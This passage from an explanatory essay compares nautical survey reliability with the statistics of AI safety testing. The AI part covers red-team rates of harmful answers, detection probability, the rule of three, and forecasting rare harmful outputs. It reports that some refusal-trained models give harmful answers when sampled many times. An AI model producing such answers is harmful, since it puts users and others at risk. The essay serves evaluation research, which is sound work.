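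For sonar, X is usually the size of an object, which takes a navigator more work to use. If surveyors measure a depth of 12 metres and rule out only cubes more than 2 metres on a side, a slightly smaller boulder could rise to about 10 metres below the surface. A thin spike could rise higher, because a system that reliably finds a cube may miss something as narrow as a mast.

Surveyors sometimes search to disprove one reported danger, such as a wreck charted decades ago from a passing ship's report. The size of area Y then depends on the uncertainty in the wreck's position. The IHO recommends searching to a distance of at least three times that uncertainty. If the position could be wrong by 500 metres, this means searching a circle at least 1.5 kilometres in radius, or about 7 square kilometres. Doubling the uncertainty makes the area four times as large. Even if surveyors find nothing, the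 hydrographic office still has to decide whether the search was good enough to take the wreck off the chart.

A survey's date matters more in some places than in others. A glacial boulder will stay where it is for thousands of years, but a ship can sink in a cleared channel the day after the survey. In its comments on the new edition, included in the IHO's *Adoption of Edition 6.2.0 of S-44* (2025), Bangladesh raised the harder case of the Ganges delta. Sandbanks there shift frequently, and muddy, noisy water makes multibeam sonar less effective, so a search is less thorough and goes out of date sooner. Bangladesh asked for guidance suited to deltas. The IHO's working group acknowledged the difficulty but thought it had more to do with chart standards than survey standards.

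A chart can also go out of date when surveyors learn more about a seabed that has not changed. One of Heck's parties in Maine, dragging on its way home to fill out a working day, struck a rock 22 feet down that even local people did not know about. The Survey put it on the chart. Some years later the new battleship Arkansas, on its way to sea trials with a local pilot, hit the same rock and suffered $80,000 in damage. The pilot had been using an old chart, and the course marked on it ran exactly over the rock.

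## How charts state what was not searched

A survey party's records show where it used its wire or sonar, but a navigator usually has only the chart. For a long time, a blank space on the chart was the main sign that nobody had measured the depth there. Hydrographic offices later added printed cautions, then small diagrams of the surveys behind each chart, and eventually grades for the quality of the survey data.

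### Blanks and cautions

Under an old navigators' rule, the water in a blank area of a chart was probably deep if the soundings around it were deep, but a blank among shallow soundings or near reefs deserved suspicion. Like the guess about undiscovered boulders off Cuttyhunk Island, the rule relies on knowledge of the seabed. Prince, who was director of charting at the Australian Hydrographic Service, gives similar advice in *Accuracy and Reliability of Charts*. The chart of Montague Sound in Western Australia shows several isolated pinnacles, which Prince says make it highly likely that there are others.

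A blank can also mean that the soundings are on another chart. The IHO's *Draft revision M-4 Section B-400 to B-429 round 4* (2005), a draft of its rules for paper charts, allowed cartographers to show little more than the coastline of an estuary or harbour on a small-scale chart, even where they had room for more. It also had separate rules for "unsurveyed areas" and for areas with inadequate depth information.

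Mariners seem to understand plain words on a chart better than subtle changes in type. The IHO's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012) covers 574 replies to its 2011 questionnaire for mariners. Among those who said they understood "Unsurveyed" and similar notes, 94% explained "Unsurveyed" correctly. Cartographers print doubtful soundings in thin upright figures instead of sloping ones. Fewer than half of the mariners thought they knew what upright figures meant, and only 36% of those were right. Many thought the figures were in different units.

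A cartographer can also draw over a gap in a survey. In January 1971 the liner Antilles hit an uncharted rock in a channel north of Mustique, in the Grenadines, and was a total loss. *The value of a nautical chart* (Oudet, 1973) compares three countries' charts of the channel. The British chart had a depth contour along both sides of the channel, with one gap. The French cartographer, working from the British chart, drew an unbroken contour. The American cartographer left out the contour north of the island, which made the edge of the danger look uncertain. The American chart showed the limits of the survey best, because the original survey sheet of 1861–62 has blanks up to 500 metres across near where the ship struck.

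The captain could have worked out some of this from the scale. Surveyors drew their lines of soundings up to a centimetre apart on the plotting sheet, so on a chart at 1:75,000 the lines could be 750 metres apart. The channel, about 400 metres wide, could have fitted between two of them. Near the rock, the surveyors sounded more closely than the scale required, at intervals of no more than 250 metres, but still missed it.

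Oudet recommended another old rule, staying at least a thumb's width from any danger on the chart. A thumb is about 2.5 centimetres wide, or 1,875 metres at that scale, which is two and a half times the widest permitted gap between lines. The rule is clever because the margin grows automatically as the survey gets coarser. It assumes a paper chart, since a navigator can enlarge an electronic one until a thumb's width represents almost no distance. Oudet also wanted the sailing directions, the books of coastal advice that ships carry, to include experts' critical estimates of each chart's worth.

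### Source diagrams

A source diagram, also called a reliability diagram, is a small map in a corner of the chart that shows which survey the data for each area came from. It gives each survey's year and scale, the organisation that carried it out, and sometimes the method used.

After the 1992 grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2, the NTSB supported putting these diagrams on American charts. It also wanted the Coast Pilot, the government's sailing directions, to include details of the surveys, including the accuracy of the soundings. The Coast Pilot had room for material that would clutter a chart. The NTSB reasoned that navigators could then judge how far to trust the depths along a particular route.

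Prince describes an Australian chart from 1992 whose source diagram listed surveys made over almost 90 years. For the oldest, in 1893–94, surveyors fixed their positions with sextants and measured depths with a lead line. Their positions could be wrong by 500 metres, and they could easily have dropped the lead between two shoals, but they were usually very good at recording rocks at or near the surface. By 1969–70 surveyors had electronic positioning good to 50 metres or better, and sonar to look between the lines. A navigator who sees only "1893" and "1970" has to know all this already. Prince thought that most mariners did not, and should not need to. Hydro International's *The Use and Misuse of Nautical Charts* likewise says that hydrographers often wrongly assume mariners know as much about surveying as they do.

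Electronic charts created a second problem, because software cannot determine from a picture labelled "lead line, 1893" whether that survey is good enough for a ship that draws 10 metres. A ship's computer can compare a planned route with the charted depths and sound an alarm where the water is too shallow, but someone has to assess the survey beforehand and store the answer in a form the computer can use.

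### Zones of confidence

The Australian Hydrographic Service made the judgement for the mariner by giving each area of a chart a grade, called a zone of confidence (ZOC). The IHO later adopted the system internationally. Paper charts show the grades in a diagram, and electronic charts hold them in a layer the navigator can switch on and off.

| Grade | Position accurate to | Depth accurate to | Full-area search? | What the navigator should expect |
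|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | Yes | Surveyors found and measured all significant features |
| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Yes | The same |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | No | Uncharted hazards are unlikely but possible |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | No | Some depths may be wrong |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | No | Some depths may be badly wrong |
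| U | – | – | – | Nobody has assessed the data |

To earn a grade, an area has to meet the standard for position, depth and search. Prince considers the search the most important. Modern multibeam surveys can earn an A, and most surveys from the 1970s onwards get a B. A survey from 1945 typically gets a C, even if the crew used sonar between the lines, because the sonar of the time was imperfect. D areas may have only scattered lines of soundings from passing ships.

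Prince says that navigators can have total confidence in A1 and A2 areas. This goes too far, since the IHO itself accepts that no system is certain to find everything. Prince also says that an object the size of an oil drum counts as significant there, whereas the criterion in the IHO's *Guidelines and Recommendations for Hydrographic Offices for the Allocation of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2025) is the same as for an Order 1a survey, a two-metre cube in all but deep water. (CATZOC is the name for the ZOC grade in electronic charts.)

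The zones on an electronic chart must cover every area that has depth data, without gaps or overlaps. A hydrographic office must therefore grade even the water it knows little about, instead of leaving an ambiguous blank as on older charts. A computer checking a route will find exactly one grade at every point.

An office can meet that rule honestly only if it can mark data as not yet assessed, which is what grade U is for. Unassessed data might turn out to be excellent, whereas D means that someone has looked and found the data poor or missing. Prince notes that completely unsurveyed water also gets a D. The risk is that an office can use U to avoid assessing its data. In *CATZOC vs ENC Usage Bands*, Ranka (2025) analysed charts distributed by PRIMAR, a Norwegian-run service, and found that 5 of the 31 producers of the smallest-scale charts had marked almost everything U. Only one of the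 72 producers of coastal charts had done so.

A captain can also use the grades to work out a safety margin. Suppose a ship draws 10 metres and its captain wants at least another metre of water beneath it, ignoring tide and squat. If the charted depth could be wrong by the full amount the grade allows, the captain needs a charted depth of about 11.6 metres in an A1 area, 12.2 metres in A2 or B, and 13.7 metres in C. The grades also allow for errors in position, so a charted rock in a C area could be 500 metres from where it appears. The captain can't calculate a margin for D or U, because neither grade sets a limit on the error.

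The margin is the same in A2 and B areas, although surveyors have searched the whole bottom only in A2. It allows for errors in the depths they measured but gives little protection against rocks they never found. The rocks that the Queen Elizabeth 2 hit were about 5 feet shallower than the nearby 39-foot sounding. At that depth, the 4-foot allowance for a B area would have been too small. The 8.5-foot allowance for a C area would have been enough, but partly by luck, because the formula does not limit how far an uncharted rock can rise above a correct sounding beside it.

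### How much of the sea has each grade

According to S-67, the IHO's guide to depth accuracy for mariners, about 40% of the world's coastal waters are in B, 30% in C, 10% in D and 15% in U. The remaining 5% or so is in A1 and A2, the only grades that require a full-area search. Ships tend to use the better-surveyed water, so the share of voyages in A areas is presumably higher.

Newer figures exist for some regions, including southern Africa and its neighbouring islands, where the IHO (2023) gives about 14% in B, 34% in C, 41% in D and 6% in U, with only 0.1% in the two A grades. The remainder had no grade. Ranka also found that chart producers were using U less in 2025 than in 2021. This is useful progress, but it mostly reflects desk work, since an office can change a U to a D without anyone taking a new sounding.

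### What a single grade hides

The ZOC diagram leaves out the survey date, which the source diagram had given and the NTSB had asked for. In the IHO's questionnaire, a minority of 47 mariners said that paper charts lacked some information about data quality. Harper's *Final Report on the Analysis of the Responses to the Mariners Questionnaire* lists the missing survey date as one of their two most common complaints. Electronic charts can hold the survey's start and end dates, but under the codes SURSTA and SUREND, and about four in five mariners said they did not know what these codes meant.

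The grade also does not show whether the bottom moves, so a rocky channel and a shifting sandbank can get the same grade after equally good surveys. Some offices lower a grade as a survey ages or after a natural disaster, but the navigator sees only the new grade, not the reason.

Combining three qualities in one letter also loses information. An area gets a C if surveyors search every square metre of it but can place what they find only to within 100 metres. An area covered by a few widely spaced lines of soundings might also get a C. A sensible mariner would keep well away from the charted rocks in the first area and worry about uncharted rocks in the second. Prince calls C a broad category, which includes colonial surveys, surveys that just miss modern standards, and geophysical surveys not made for navigation.

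Harper had earlier found significant differences in how offices assigned these letters to old surveys, so the quality of the data could change during an ocean crossing even if every chart showed the same grade. When the IHO later asked 12 offices about their methods, all of them used broadly the same criteria for recent surveys. For older surveys, which often came with few records, they relied on rules about the survey's age and technique.

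### Whether mariners use the grades

In the IHO's questionnaire, 149 of the 193 mariners who answered the question about electronic charts (77%) did not use the ZOC display. But 82 of the 109 who had a ZOC diagram on their paper charts (75%) said they used it. The IHO concluded that mariners disliked the electronic version, not the grades themselves.

This is partly right. The electronic display fills each zone with stars and uses the most stars for the best-surveyed water, so it clutters the areas where the depths are most reliable. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because only 22% of paper-chart users said their charts had a ZOC diagram, and people who have noticed the diagram are probably more likely to use it. The replies are also little evidence that grades improve on source diagrams, since 73% of mariners with access to source diagrams said they used them. Some of those mariners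 may still have drawn the wrong conclusions from the diagrams.

Mariners who ignored source or ZOC diagrams most often said they had sailed the same route many times before. Among those who gave reasons of their own for ignoring source diagrams, the most common was that they trusted the charts to be correct. Of the ZOC diagram users who answered, about 73% planned routes through better-surveyed water. The practice they mentioned most was to avoid areas rated C or worse and take care in areas rated B. These are self-reports from 2011, before most large ships had to carry electronic charts.

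An accident in the Canadian Arctic shows how a crew can go wrong by reading a few soundings as if they described everything between them. On 24 August 2018 the expedition leader of the cruise ship Akademik Ioffe, worried about wind and waves, asked to go somewhere more sheltered than the planned destination. The new route went through narrows that none of the crew had visited before. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M18C0225*, the chart had three soundings there, of 71, 92 and 67 metres, and no marked hazards. The ship drew 5.9 metres. The master judged the passage safe and wrote in the plan that the least depth would be 50 metres.

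At 11:09 the ship had 100 metres of water under its keel. Four minutes later it ran onto a rocky shoal at 7.6 knots. The crew had turned off the echo sounders' shallow-water alarms, and nobody was watching the displays closely. None of the 163 people on board was hurt, but the rock opened two fuel tanks and two ballast tanks.

The ship had travelled about 950 metres in those four minutes. In parts of the Arctic, the only depths come from hydrographers who fly across the ice by helicopter and take one sounding every 2,000 metres, so a slope like this could lie entirely between two soundings. On a square grid with that spacing, a shoal 500 metres across has about a 5% chance of having a sounding on it.

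The ZOC allowance would not have helped. Even in a C area, it is only a little over 5 metres at a depth of 67 metres, and this rock rose about 60 metres above that depth. The thumb rule would have worked much better. On the 1:500,000 paper chart, a thumb covers 12.5 kilometres, and the narrows were less than 6 millimetres wide, or 3 kilometres. Canada's sailing directions for the Arctic also warn that in some areas soundings through the ice are among the only data, but the ship did not carry the directions.

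Transport Canada approved the new route within 23 minutes, after checking only whether the ship was strong enough for the ice. The board thought crews needed more protection and recommended mandatory measures to reduce the risk for passenger ships in these waters. By April 2019, surveyors had covered 14% of Canada's Arctic waters to modern or adequate standards.

Two cargo ships ran aground in the same region in the summer of 2025. The Rosaire A. Desgagnés hit an uncharted shoal in Pelly Bay on 23 August, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation M25C0219*. Two weeks later the Thamesborg grounded in Franklin Strait, where gCaptain reported that the soundings dated from the 1980s and were 2,000 metres apart. The board's *Marine transportation safety investigation M25C0241* says the Thamesborg also hit an uncharted shoal. But according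 to Radio Canada International's *Thamesborg grounding update*, the Canadian Coast Guard said that navigational products for the area included a reported shoal nearby, and that nobody yet knew whether charting had played any part.

On a chart, "reported" means that someone has said a danger is there and no surveyor has confirmed it. In the IHO's questionnaire, 64% of the mariners who thought they understood the abbreviation for it explained it wrongly, mostly because they left out that nobody had confirmed the report. They might still have steered clear of the charted spot, but they could miss that an unconfirmed report is also a sign of a poorly surveyed area, where there may be other shoals that nobody has reported.

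### The successor to ZOC

After the questionnaire, the IHO's working group on data quality rejected the ZOC system for S-101, the next standard for electronic charts, according to Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data*. The group promised an improved method but kept most of the old one. CCOM's *Innovative Approaches to Support Precision Navigation* explains that S-101 replaces grades A1 to D with 1 to 5, and U with 6, but keeps the same limits for position, depth and coverage.

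The assessments behind the grade have improved because hydrographic offices now have to judge position, depth and coverage separately. A navigator or a computer can therefore tell a thorough search with poor positions from a sparse survey with good ones. The IHO has also dropped the stars and added an "Oceanic" grade for water deeper than 200 metres, where survey quality makes no difference to a ship on the surface. That grade formalises part of the old rule about blanks, though an office still has to be satisfied that the water is that deep.

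S-101 also has an entry for how likely the seabed is to change, but hydrographers have found it harder to agree on what should follow from it. The Australian office (AHO) proposed in *Quality of Bathymetric Data (QoBD) and ECDIS performance* (2020) that the ship's chart display should automatically lower the grade where the bottom was likely to change. The IHO's *DQWG Report* (2020) records that British representatives were uncomfortable with the new entry itself. The IHO's *Proposed Remodelling of Quality of Bathymetric Data* (2021) raised the practical difficulty that the display would first have to work out the grade from its separate parts. In 2024, Australia was still proposing guidance on how to downgrade areas likely to change.

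Navigators may soon have less need to switch on the quality layer. Under the performance standard for the next generation of chart displays, alarms and route checks must take the accuracy of the data into account, on both old and new charts. The IHO's *20th Meeting of the Data Quality Working Group (DQWG)* (2025) stresses that this will work properly only if offices grade their waters consistently. Until now an inconsistent grade has mattered only to the minority of mariners who looked at it, but it could soon trigger or prevent an alarm on any ship with the new equipment. The change will take time. Burch's *Notes on S-100 and the Eventual S-101 ENC Display Standard* (2026) reports that in June 2026 all electronic charts still followed the old standard and stored survey dates under SUREND.

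## What a null result shows, and how much

A chart's grade shows roughly how thoroughly surveyors searched an area, but a navigator also wants to know the chance that they missed a rock. That depends partly on the search and partly on how likely a rock was before anyone looked. Similarly, when a test finds no dangerous capability in an AI model, the chance that the model has one anyway depends partly on the test and partly on how likely the capability was beforehand.

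Medical researchers have long had this problem with one kind of null result, a trial that finds no clear difference between two treatments. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling such trials "negative". One trial they discussed compared the drug octreotide with an older treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the researchers needed 1,800 patients, but they studied only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. They found no clear difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

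Weak null results can accumulate even when an effect is real. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a statistically significant benefit, but the combined results of all 24 showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

The slogan in Altman and Bland's title is a good warning about weak tests but false if taken literally. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous. That 30% is the average of the chances they would give after seeing the model succeed in a test and after seeing it fail, weighted by how likely each result is. If a success would raise the figure, a failure must lower it. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* makes this argument and adds that the effect can be tiny. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is very little evidence that an intermediate species never lived. The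 philosopher Elliott Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as meaning that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence.

### From detection probability to belief

If 30 of 100 models have a dangerous capability and a test has a detection probability, *d*, of 0.9, the test finds the capability in 27 of the 30 and misses it in 3. The other 70 models also get a null result, because they can't do the task. Of the 73 models with null results, 3, or about 4%, have the capability.

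If *p* is the chance of the capability before the test, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a null result:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

This version assumes the test never finds a capability that isn't there. If the probability that the capability exists is 30% before the test, a null result lowers it to about 4% if *d* is 0.9, 18% if *d* is 0.5 and 28% if *d* is 0.1. If *d* is 0.02, roughly the 1939 survey's chance of crossing a boulder off Cuttyhunk Island, it falls only to 29.6%.

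The calculation is simpler with odds, because a null result multiplies them by 1 − *d*. If two tests each have a 50% chance of detecting the capability and miss things for different reasons, as two different sonar systems do, then two null results cut the odds to a quarter and leave a chance of about 10% that the capability is present.

The starting probability that the danger is present matters as much as the test. If it is 80% instead of 30%, a null result with *d* at 0.9 still leaves a 29% probability. The starting probability should usually be higher for each new generation of models, so a test that was reassuring about last year's model may be too weak for this year's. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) proposes a mathematical model for tracking dangerous capabilities over time, to help policymakers see how testing could give early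 warning.

People who disagree about *d* will also disagree about what a null result shows. Anyone can calculate *d* for a rock and a set of survey lines from the geometry, but evaluators have to measure it for an AI model, for instance by running the test on another model that they know has the capability. Until they do, a sceptic can reasonably assume a low *d* and ignore the result.

Evaluators also lose information if they record only that the model did not succeed. On The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range, a model that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 3 have both failed to take over the network, but stopping at step 31 is a strong sign that the model could finish with a little more help.

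### The rule of three

So far, we have assumed that a model either has the capability or lacks it. Many dangers are easier to describe as a rate, because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

Suppose evaluators run *n* independent tests and see no harmful answers. If the true rate is *r*, each test has a 1 − *r* chance of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean set would happen only 5% of the time:

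(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = −2.996. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so the bound on *r* is about 3/*n*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the advice for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming no deaths or complications in keyhole operations. They looked at published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The higher bound corresponds to only 25 operations without either outcome.

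For 520 clean tests, the bound is 0.57%, which allows up to about 5,700 harmful answers in every million uses. Similarly, if 520 soundings were taken at random points in a square kilometre of seabed and none was shallower than 40 feet, up to 0.57% of the bottom could still be shallower than that. That area could hold more than 500 boulders as wide as the one the Queen Elizabeth 2 hit.

The bound is an upper limit rather than a best guess, and the true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argued that statisticians should estimate the rate by combining the clean result with whatever else they know, such as how often similar drugs cause reactions. Assuming no other knowledge does not give a single estimate, because there is more than one way to represent ignorance. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely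 beforehand, 520 clean tests give an expected rate of 0.19%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.10%. Winkler and colleagues also warned that a deliberately cautious figure can mislead when used in further calculations.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose evaluators run 520 clean tests on each of ten kinds of request, and users make all ten equally often. Averaging the ten bounds gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the overall rate. Treating the results as 5,200 clean tests gives 0.058%, a tenth as much. The lower bound is right for the overall rate, but any one kind of request could still have a rate as high as 0.57%.

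### How many clean tests are enough

The rarer a harm is, the less a clean result shows about it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how quickly the evidence weakens. The table gives the chance that a model passes every test despite producing harmful answers at the rate in the left column. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

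| True rate of harm | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | Tests needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Kaur calls these figures false-certification probabilities. Each is the chance that a model with a given rate of harm passes every test. The chance that a model is dangerous once it has passed also depends on how likely the danger was judged to be before testing. Bayes' rule applies as before, with 100% minus Kaur's figure as the detection probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a given rate of harm and a 70% chance that its rate is zero. After 520 clean tests, the 30% falls to 0.2% if the given rate is 1 in 100,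 to 20% if it is 1 in 1,000, and only to 29% if it is 1 in 10,000.

In practice, people more often need to tell a dangerous rate of harm from a tolerable one than from zero. Kaur compares a model with a given rate of harm to one with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean tests shift the odds towards the safer model by a factor of nearly 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 1.3, which is close to no evidence.

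Kaur also compares a clean set with a set that has one harmful answer. For 520 tests and a dangerous rate of 1%, the clean set provides 1.4 times as much evidence. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the safer model. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520 tests on average, so even one is fewer than expected. If the dangerous rate is 0.1%, the single harmful answer favours the more dangerous model and is stronger evidence than the clean set.

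A decision-maker can work out how many tests to run from how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If the safe model does harm half as often as the dangerous one, that takes 915 tests when the dangerous rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. These numbers would roughly halve if the safe model never did harm.

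Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the most anyone could reasonably run. If the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean tests would not halve the odds. Kaur does not claim that help with chemical or biological weapons is this rare, because nobody has good measurements. But if it is, more prompts will not settle the matter, and developers will need another kind of evidence.

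Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder still. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and Altman and Bland complained that most trials had too little. If the rate of harmful answers falls from 1% to 0.5%, a test with AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

### When the tests are not independent

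All of these figures are valid only if the tests are independent, and the prompts in real test sets often are not. Their writers tend to produce many variations of a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so ten variations provide less evidence than ten independent tests.

The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 153, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

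Repeated answers to the same prompt raise the same problem. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts five times each and reported four cases of a response worse than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 prompts is a useful rate, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can work out the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

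Human testers make the counting harder because they learn as they go. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one test, not a hundred. That test may still be strong evidence, which is why improving a test is often better than repeating it. Suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward acceptable by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would if the dangerous rate were 0.1% and the tolerable rate half that. The percentages are Kaur's illustration, not measurements.

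### Claims of absence from too few attempts

Evaluations of difficult tasks use far fewer trials than AdvBench has prompts. Claude Mythos Preview had 10 attempts at The Last Ones. If another model failed all 10, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be 26%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 35% chance of failing all 10 attempts, yet an attacker who ran it 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

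*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats a claim of absence as something evaluators have to prove. They first choose a success rate that would be too high, and can claim absence only if the model succeeds so rarely that a true rate that high is implausible. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this standard to published results and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

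Such a test can reject a model whose true success rate is well below the limit. If the limit is 1% and evaluators allow no successes, they need 299 failures in a row. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would still have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once and being rejected. Evaluators can avoid this by running more trials and allowing a few successes.

Testing many capabilities at once creates the opposite risk, that a test will wrongly clear one of them by chance. If a model were right at the limit for each of 20 unrelated capabilities, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, there would be a 64% chance of at least one wrong claim of absence. The Bonferroni correction, one of those Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, divides the 5% by 20, so each capability needs 597 clean trials instead of 299.

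They also propose that evaluators check the evidence as they go and stop once it is strong enough either way, instead of fixing the number of trials beforehand. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. For a task that takes a model hours and costs hundreds of dollars a run, that saving could determine whether anyone collects enough evidence.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

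A sample also contains some evidence about what it has missed. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces one way of using this evidence to Bletchley Park, where the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good broke codes during the Second World War. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 1,000 user requests and sorts them by kind of task. Most kinds turn up many times, but 40 turn up exactly once. If the developer set aside each request in turn and looked for another of the same kind among the other 999, there would be no match for 40 of them. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request will be of a kind missing from the sample is therefore 40/1,000, or 4%. If users send a million requests a day, about 40,000 will be of kinds the developer has never looked at.

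*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians applied the same kind of reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary. They used the words that appear only a few times in his works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 others that never appear in them.

Small samples give only rough estimates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) provides an error guarantee: an estimate from 1,000 requests will be within about 16 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, and one from 100,000 requests will be within 1.6 points. The typical error is much smaller than these worst-case figures.

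Deciding what counts as a kind is a more serious difficulty. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the method to text that a program has grouped by shared words. Paraphrases go into separate groups, which inflates the number of groups that appear only once, so the paper treats its results as upper limits. Broad categories have the opposite effect. If the developer sorts every request into "coding", "writing" and "other", none of the three will appear just once, and the estimate will fall to zero even though no one has learned anything.

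A kind of task can also appear in a test once without being tested properly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to estimate how much of a system's use will fall in situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. Like the original, the extended method measures how common the neglected situations are, not how dangerous they are. The method also can't estimate unseen kinds of failure from a clean result, because there are no failures to sort into kinds.

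### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Evaluators can learn more from a clean result if they measure how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating the chance that each query produces the harmful behaviour, even when that chance is one in a million. It then uses the most dangerous queries in a small sample to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set.

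The prediction assumes that the highest risks follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. This tenfold increase in queries cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, so the worst query in 10,000 would have about a 0.2% chance of producing harm, and the worst in 100,000 about a 1.7% chance. Someone who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing alarming.

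Jones and colleagues convert the probabilities to a scale on which this pattern is a straight line, then fit the line to the ten highest values. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that its estimates use only the few observations that matter for extrapolation, so the effective sample is much smaller than the full one.

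Tests of the method used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method predicted the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled queries. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. Most of the experiments measured only the chance of one particular harmful sentence, though a model could give the same information in many other words.

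Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found more evidence that rare failures are widespread. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

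Another program judged which answers were harmful, and with this many answers, even rare mistakes matter. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests, even from a perfectly safe model. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the program makes mistakes less often than that, so they probably explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

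Asking 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the inner workings of a model to make it more likely to comply, collected its harmful answers, and gave each one less weight the more the alteration had raised its probability. An answer that the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to give counted as a thousandth of an answer. They could use these estimates to predict both the average and the worst risk for queries they had not tested, which supports the general approach of Jones and colleagues. But they found that innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude.

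*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the straight line assumes that the pattern continues as far as the prediction goes and that the sample includes the most dangerous kinds of task. If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear among 1,000 queries but common enough to appear among 100,000, the prediction can be much too low. In one case with natural prompts, the paper shows that the highest scores lay above the line. A hydrographer would make the same mistake by using the tops of many sandbanks to predict the shallowest point in an area that also has a few boulders.

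### What a low rate leaves open

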